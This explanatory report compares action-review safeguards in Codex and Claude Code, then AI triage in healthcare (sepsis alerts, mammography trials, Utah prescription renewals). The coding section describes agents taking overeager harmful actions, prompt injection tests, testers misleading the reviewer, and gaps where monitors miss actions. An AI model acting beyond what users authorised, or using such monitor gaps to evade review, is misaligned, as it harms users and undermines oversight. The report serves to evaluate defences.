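Two of the agent's decisions affect whether an action reaches the user. The agent decides whether to request access and, if the reviewer denies the request, whether to try something else or ask the user. The second decision is less worrying because the reviewer has already stopped the original action and the Codex app lists denied requests for the user. But the user has to check that list to learn about the four denials that the agent handled alone.

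Trębacz and colleagues also report an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions. This rate measures convenience, because it counts the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox as approved although nobody reviewed them. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests.

The safety tests mostly used artificial cases because dangerous requests are rare in the company's own traffic. Some involved overeager agents, which take harmful steps that the user didn't intend. Others involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file.

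| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The reviewer missed about one overeager action in ten. This rate is more relevant to the log upload than the 99.3% figure, because no attacker is involved and the agent is trying to help. The lower score across all prompt-injection categories may understate the reviewer's performance. Trębacz and colleagues judged that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and they often agreed with that rating. The MonitoringBench score is more lenient than the others because a run counts as caught if the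 reviewer would reject any one of its actions.

All these scores assume that the action reaches the reviewer. The share of harmful actions that Auto-review stops is:

share that need to cross the boundary × share of those that the reviewer denies

If 60% of an agent's harmful actions needed to cross the sandbox boundary and the reviewer denied 90% of those, Auto-review would stop 54% of all harmful actions. A reviewer that denied every one would raise the total only to 60%. The first limit OpenAI lists in its documentation is that Auto-review "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary". The 60% is illustrative, and the actual share would depend heavily on how much the sandbox allowed. A tight sandbox also makes the remaining 40% less harmful on average.

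The reviewer can also misjudge cases it does receive. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. They recommend additional monitoring for models that hide their intentions. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review and the sandbox with separate agent identities and records of the agents' actions.

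Users can also weaken the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python code can do almost anything, so this rule lets the agent do almost anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends allowing only narrow commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. If too many routine actions need review, it advises adjusting the sandbox first.

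### The upload in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode takes the decision to request review away from the agent. Anthropic divides actions into three tiers:

1. Actions on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files in the project folder run without a check, because the user can inspect them later and undo them through version control.
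3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This tier includes most shell commands (text commands to the operating system), web requests and file operations outside the project.

The upload is in the third tier. The agent issues the command as it would any other, and Claude Code holds it until the classifier has decided. The agent doesn't need to recognize that the log is sensitive or that the user might object.

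Anthropic's current documentation lists some exceptions. The user can write rules that block certain commands or always require the user's approval, and these rules apply before the classifier runs. Edits to a few sensitive files inside the project, including the agent's own settings, also go to the classifier. If the agent tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code prompts the user directly. In the terminal, it denies the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes.

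Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions. If these stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic considers many of these rules nearly equivalent to allowing every shell command.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the command runs. If it blocks the action, it moves to the second stage, where it reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check is needed only occasionally.

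When judging the upload, the classifier would see the user's request to diagnose the report and the command that sends a file to an outside address. It wouldn't see the agent's explanation, which might persuade it to allow the upload. It also wouldn't see the contents of the log, because Anthropic removes the results of commands in case they contain an attacker's instructions.

The classifier can often judge an action without seeing the agent's reasons or the results of its lookups. It doesn't need the agent's reasons for sending private files to a stranger if the user never asked for that. But sometimes the missing information would be useful. If the agent cancels a computing job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

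In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's comments and the command results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, perhaps because the shorter record was easier to read and contained less of the agent's framing. Showing it only the commands led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages and the commands. The current version also receives the project's standing instructions and, before some destructive commands, a report on whether the user has unsaved work in version control.

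### Errors at each stage

Anthropic measured needless blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

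The second stage reconsiders only the actions that the first stage blocked and can release them, so it reduces needless blocks but increases misses. It cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 out of 10,000, and raised the number of artificial leaks missed from 18 to 57 out of 1,000.

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are and how harmful it is to miss one. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions and allows about one extra dangerous action. The first stage alone would be better only if that miss were at least 800 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block often leads to just one retry, so the second stage probably makes sense for moderate risks. But missing an action that could destroy a company's main database could easily be 800 times as bad as a needless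 block.

This is a reason to treat the worst actions differently, and Anthropic has since done so for data leaks. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

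### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the version history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that as continuing permission.

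The classifier could make the same mistake with the upload. If the user had earlier said "send the test results to the log service", the classifier might wrongly treat this as permission to send the customer log too. The command would look almost identical, and the classifier would have to detect that the file was different and more sensitive. Anthropic tried to fix such mistakes by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

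Anthropic's current documentation requires the user's consent to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, saying "You can force-push" (overwrite history on the server) doesn't remove a block unless the user also names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. This standard addresses the right problem, though a model still has to interpret what the user said.

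A user's prohibitions can also be lost. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send its changes to the server, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and compaction, which shortens the conversation, can remove it. This apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. A separate classifier doesn't prevent this if it reads the same shortened conversation as the agent. Anthropic recommends writing a deny rule, which the software stores outside the conversation.

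### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

A limit on the number of attempts is useful because the classifier can make a mistake on each one. If it missed 17% of dangerous attempts independently, the chance of at least one miss in three would be 43%. Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the chance is probably lower, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

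Anthropic originally described auto mode as ending an unattended run when it reached either limit, because nobody was there to answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This preserves useful work when the classifier is too strict, but repeated blocks no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps pursuing something it shouldn't.

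### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week. Anthropic says recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, although an organization can choose a different default and certain health-care configurations still start in manual mode.

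Anthropic justified the change partly with its study of paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

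This comparison suggests that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people practice it, but users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, such as changing live systems. Anthropic also looked only at flagged sessions, so the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Two outside groups tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate on the unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

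Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times.

| | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results favor Claude Code overall, but they don't show that its classifier is better than Auto-review. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. In Codex, the attack success rate was about 70% lower in Auto-review mode than with full access, but turning on Auto-review also turns on the sandbox, which may account for some of the drop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may be out of date.

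### How the two designs differ

| | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | The agent's request to leave the sandbox, or a rule that requires approval | Claude Code, for every action outside the first two tiers |
| What no reviewer checks | Actions that the sandbox or a rule allows | File reads and searches, most edits in the project folder, and commands that a narrow rule allows |
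| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's visible comments, commands and results | The user's messages, project instructions and commands |
| What happens to the upload if the agent doesn't ask | The sandbox blocks it | The classifier checks it |
| What happens if the reviewer gives no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| When a person gets involved | The agent asks after a denial, or Codex ends the turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in 50 reviews | The agent asks after a block, a rule requires it, or the session reaches 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |

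Both products would probably stop the upload. They are more likely to differ if the agent runs a shell command that deletes the user's new, unsaved script from the project folder. The standard Codex sandbox allows this, so nobody reviews it. Claude Code sends the command to the classifier, which by default should block commands that permanently destroy files from before the session.

Codex offers stronger protection than Claude Code against actions outside the sandbox. If Codex's agent never requests network access, the log stays on the machine, even if the agent is confident that sharing it would be fine. Claude Code's protection depends on its classifier's judgement, so if the classifier wrongly allows the upload, only another barrier set up by the user could stop it.

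Claude Code has its own sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services operate outside it. With the sandbox on, a command that needs the network must come with a list of the addresses it will contact. The classifier reviews the command and the list together, and if it approves, the sandbox opens only those addresses and only for that command. The upload would then need the classifier's approval, and even if approved, it could send the log only to the listed addresses.

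This combination gives the agent fewer ways to avoid review than either product's standard setup. However, the sandbox takes effort to configure, each classifier check causes a short delay, and users on some accounts pay for the computing that the checks use.

Auto mode also reduces another kind of oversight by encouraging Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The classifier partly makes up for this by blocking dangerous guesses, but it doesn't help with wrong guesses that look harmless, such as calculating a sales report in the wrong currency. The code might run, pass every check and still produce a report that the user can't use. A question at the start might have prevented this, and users who want the agent to ask can say so in their request.

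Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on. A user can follow this advice and keep using auto mode by writing rules that always require a person's approval for commands that make such changes.

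## AI that decides which cases a clinician checks

Hospitals and screening programs use AI to pick out the patients and scans that most need a clinician's attention. If the AI fails to flag a case that needs attention, how much that matters depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't flag.

| If the AI raises nothing | Examples | What the patient loses if the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician still sees the case | Sepsis alerts; the German PRAIM study | A warning the clinician might have needed |
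| One clinician reads the scan instead of two | The Swedish MASAI trial | A second chance for someone to notice |
| No clinician reads it | Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays; Utah's prescription renewals, once doctors stop checking each one | Any check by a doctor before the result or drug goes out |

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold. Nurses and doctors look after the patient whether or not there is an alert, but the absence of one may reassure them.

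Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on data from outside Epic. That test and several later ones found that the model was poor at separating patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results for Epic's first version ranged from 47% to 83%.

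One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order adds little to what the doctor knows.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version at the same sites. To compare sites, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

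| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score limit that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score before onset | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught before onset | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row follows from the 60% figure and the row above it. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so a patient who met the criteria for sepsis before then had no usable score. Wong and colleagues left these patients out when they calculated the 60%. Many of them may have been so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital that expected warnings for 60% of all its sepsis patients would be too optimistic.

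Lowering the limit would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts. Even at the limits in the table, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, which could make them less attentive.

The true number of missed cases may also be higher. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so their count omits any patient whose sepsis went untreated because both the staff and the model missed it.

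As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the better version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening program, the AI gave its warning only after a radiologist had judged a scan normal, so the radiologist had to form an opinion without help.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray) independently, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. For each scan, the radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software that included the AI.

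The software tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The table shows outcomes for the 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist read their scans with the AI.

| Step | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
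| Alert shown after a radiologist judged the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one displayed alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. That is a much higher yield than the sepsis alerts had over 12 hours, partly because the software showed no alert when the radiologist had already seen the problem. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, so the safety net could account for most of the gain.

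Some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the women. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists still read the scans that the AI tagged "normal", so the cancers they found there show what the AI might miss if it worked alone. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000.

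This difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. It could also arise if they looked less carefully at scans tagged normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert, so the 20 cancers are a minimum.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The number of scans to read would have fallen by 56.7%, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in the tagged scans, so it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

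### One reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial went further and removed one of the two radiologists from most scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the researchers randomly assigned women in the national screening program to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

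| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,033 women** | | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Later analysis** | | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results, in which radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Using one reader instead of two for every scan would cut the reading by 50%, so a 44% cut implies that only about one scan in eight still had two readers.

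Radiologists found more cancers even though most scans had one reader instead of two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read, which probably explains the increase. The trial tested the two functions together, so removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed while the decision support helped find more than enough others to make up for them. A clinic that used the AI only to assign readers couldn't count on the same result.

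Norwegian data give some idea of how many cancers the rule would leave to one radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%.

### Why interval cancers matter

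An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman notices a symptom. A screening program normally does no further tests after a normal result, so it doesn't learn of a missed cancer at the time. Doctors find interval cancers regardless of how the AI scored the scan or how many radiologists read it, which makes these cancers the best available evidence of missed escalations in screening.

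In the MASAI trial, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than with standard reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check that the rate wasn't meaningfully worse, and this is a strong result for a system that nearly halves the reading.

The trial also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Sensitivity is easier to improve than the interval cancer rate because it also rises when screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. If screening finds 50 cancers and another 18 appear before the next round, sensitivity is 50/68, or 74%. If new software finds 14 more cancers, all of them harmless, sensitivity rises to 64/82, or 78%, even though the same 18 cancers still appear before the next round.

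In the Norwegian comparison, how much a software update appeared to help depended on the outcome measured. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at flagging those they had missed.

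Interval cancers are an imperfect measure because some grow too fast for any reader to have seen them at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31%).

If that share applied elsewhere, a system that missed twice as many visible cancers would raise the interval cancer rate by only 31%. By the same reasoning, the 12% reduction in MASAI would be equivalent to catching nearly two in five of the visible cancers that standard reading missed. These figures are rough, since radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer may see signs they would otherwise have overlooked, and AI may detect signs that radiologists can't see.

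### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some researchers propose letting AI report normal chest X-rays by itself. The AI would send the images it classifies as abnormal to a radiologist and issue a final report on the rest.

The case for letting AI decide which X-rays a radiologist checks is strongest where radiologists can't keep up with the workload. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Patients also get little human oversight while their X-rays wait to be read. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images, which may make them more likely to overlook an abnormal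 one.

The same low rate of disease makes the AI's accuracy hard to judge from its normal reports alone. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an abnormality. The AI correctly clears half of the 9,000 healthy patients and wrongly clears 1% of the 1,000 patients with an abnormality.

| | Reported as normal, unread | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Patients with an abnormality | 10 | 990 |

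The AI is right in 99.8% of the cases it reports as normal, and it reduces the radiologists' work by 45%. But an AI that missed five times as many abnormalities would still be right in 98.9% of the cases it reported as normal. Ten missed cases of mild arthritis would matter far less than ten missed lung cancers, so a hospital also needs to know which conditions the AI misses.

Under the UK proposal, the clinician who ordered the X-ray could also ask a radiologist to review it. This trigger doesn't depend on the AI. A doctor whose patient has been coughing up blood has good reason to question a normal report. The trigger works less well for patients without symptoms, because the doctor has no evidence against the report.

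The proposal would change how UK hospitals work, since radiologists or other trained staff currently report the images. Studies of the AI's accuracy on past X-rays can't establish whether clinicians would use the second route often enough.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The AI can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. State and federal law don't normally allow an AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

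The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other drugs, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the prescription to a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when a request goes to a doctor instead.

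| Trigger | Depends on the AI's judgement? |
|---|---|
| The database shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose | Little, since the evidence comes from outside |
| The case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication | Yes |
| The patient asks for a doctor | No |
| The pharmacist has a concern | No |

The agreement also limits the AI to a list of 192 drugs, which excludes controlled substances. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI, though they may know little about the patient's recent health.

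The AI's own trigger relies heavily on what the patient reports. Suppose a patient taking metformin, a diabetes drug, forgets to mention a recent test that showed failing kidneys, which can make the drug dangerous. If the AI doesn't see the test result, the request looks routine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this problem and examines whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides, lists improved requirements for such records among the changes to the pilot.

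The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterward.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months. Doctors were reviewing every case, so the early results show both kinds of error. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

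| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the request | 193 | 87 |

In the 65 disagreements over renewals, the first doctor wanted more information. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the renewal was appropriate, but neither doctor would have approved about 22 of them on the information available. The number of missed escalations per 1,000 requests is therefore between 22 and 65, depending on whether one doctor or both must object. In the other 87 disagreements, the doctor thought the AI had been too cautious.

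The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review. According to the state's slides, the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary cases, but doctors who all see the same incomplete history may make the same mistake.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. Needless escalations are easy to see, which creates pressure to escalate less. During the first phase, the company can check whether such a change also increases missed escalations. In the third phase, doctors will review at most one in ten renewals, apart from any where something else triggers a check.

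A small early review also provides little evidence about rare dangers. If one patient in 1,000 received a seriously harmful renewal, there would be a 78% chance of no such case among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of none among the first 1,250. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status page, written about three months into the pilot, noted no reports of serious safety incidents. That result was likely at that stage even if the AI sometimes made dangerous mistakes.

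The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward, and in April it called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This was a good answer then, but it won't apply once the second phase begins. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

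It is also unclear how many cases doctors will review in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. If the 10% figure is right, doctors would review the cases of about 100 of the next 1,000 patients.

Doctronic's agreement uses the rate at which doctors agree with its AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah has been stricter with Legion, another company in its program. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second before random sampling begins. Doctronic's early rate of 91% would miss both thresholds, as would the 97% rate that counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. A fixed minimum makes it harder to relax oversight just because the AI has handled a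 certain number of patients.

Utah is extending the approach. By October 2026, its program included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### A separate module that chooses who decides

In most of these systems, a clinician checks a case if the AI's score falls on one side of a threshold that people have chosen. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to rely on a clinician. It is a practical method related to learning to defer, but it leaves the original AI unchanged.

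CoDoC needs a record of the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome for each past case. It uses these records to identify the scores at which the AI tends to do better than the clinician and those at which it tends to do worse. When a new scan arrives, the AI scores it, and CoDoC uses that score to select whether the AI or the clinician decides. The table gives an invented example for mammograms.

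| AI's score | AI was right | Clinicians were right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 99.6% | 99.2% | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 72% | 86% | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 94% | 91% | AI |

Clinicians and AI often have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognizing severe scarring, and the AI was better at recognizing early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

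Unlike a simple confidence limit, CoDoC takes account of how well clinicians do. The AI also has no say in where the limits are.

But CoDoC still uses the AI's own score to decide which scans a clinician checks. Suppose the AI scores 10,000 scans below 0.2 and calls them all normal, but 40 of the women have cancer, so it makes 40 errors. Clinicians would miss only 10 of the cancers but would wrongly recall 70 healthy women, making 80 errors. If CoDoC treats all errors alike, it leaves these scans to the AI, and 30 women miss a diagnosis that a clinician would have made.

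The designer can fix part of this by giving missed cancers more weight. If one missed cancer counts for more than about 2.3 needless recalls, the clinicians become the better choice. The module would then have to send them all 10,000 scans, because the scores don't show which 30 they need to see. To pick out those 30, the module would need information other than the score, such as whether the woman has noticed a lump.

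Using the module can also make it harder to update. Once the AI decides all the low-scoring cases, clinicians no longer give an opinion on them, so the hospital stops collecting evidence of whether clinicians have become better than the AI at judging those cases.

### When patients or scanners change

A score limit works only while the scores keep roughly the same meaning. The sepsis model needed a limit of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch the same share of cases, even after each health system had tuned the model. A hospital that copied Emory's limit could miss far more cases than it expected.

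Scores can also change after an AI goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service. The AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect the women's care. The new data differed so much from the earlier set that they had to recalibrate the limits. If the AI had already been deciding which scans to leave unread, some women might have gone without a reading before anyone noticed the change.

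CoDoC is exposed to the same problem. In the invented example, suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.05. A scan that would have scored 0.23 now scores 0.18, so the module leaves it to the AI, even though clinicians have done better than the AI on such scans. Clinicians receive fewer cases, and the hospital may take this as a sign of growing efficiency. A software update can have a similar effect. In the Norwegian comparison, the new version gave the top score to a different share of cancers than the old one did.

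A hospital can watch for some of these changes without waiting for patients' outcomes. The limits in PRAIM were meant to tag about 60% of scans as normal and to trigger the safety net for about 1.5%. The actual rates were 56.7% and 1.5%, and a sudden change in either would have been a reason to investigate.

This check works best when a change affects all the scores. PRAIM's radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. If a new scanner caused the AI to start tagging half of those cancers as normal, the share of scans with that tag would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, from 56.7% to 57.0%, which staff would probably attribute to ordinary variation. If radiologists were still reading those scans, they could find many of the cancers and notice the problem within weeks. Otherwise, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

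## Alerts and the people who answer them

An alert in a plane or a car has to come early enough to be useful, because the vehicle keeps moving while someone works out what the alert means, whereas a mammogram can wait for a second reading. Some alerts have failed because they went silent or came too late. Others come so often that people stop reading them, or arrive by the hundred when only a few people are there to answer.

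### A stall warning that fell silent

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in the early hours of June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later and reconstructed the flight's last minutes.

The plane was cruising on autopilot, with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain on a rest break. At 2:10 a.m. UTC, the speed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot took the controls and raised the nose. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

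The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack gets too large. The pilots had no direct display of this angle, so the warning was especially important.

| Time | What happened | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and a copilot takes over and raises the nose | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:51 | The angle of attack is about 6 degrees and rising | Starts to sound continuously |
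| About 2:11:45 | The angle is over 40 degrees, and the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Stops |
| Shortly after 2:12:15 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the angle decreases | Sounds again |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends | |

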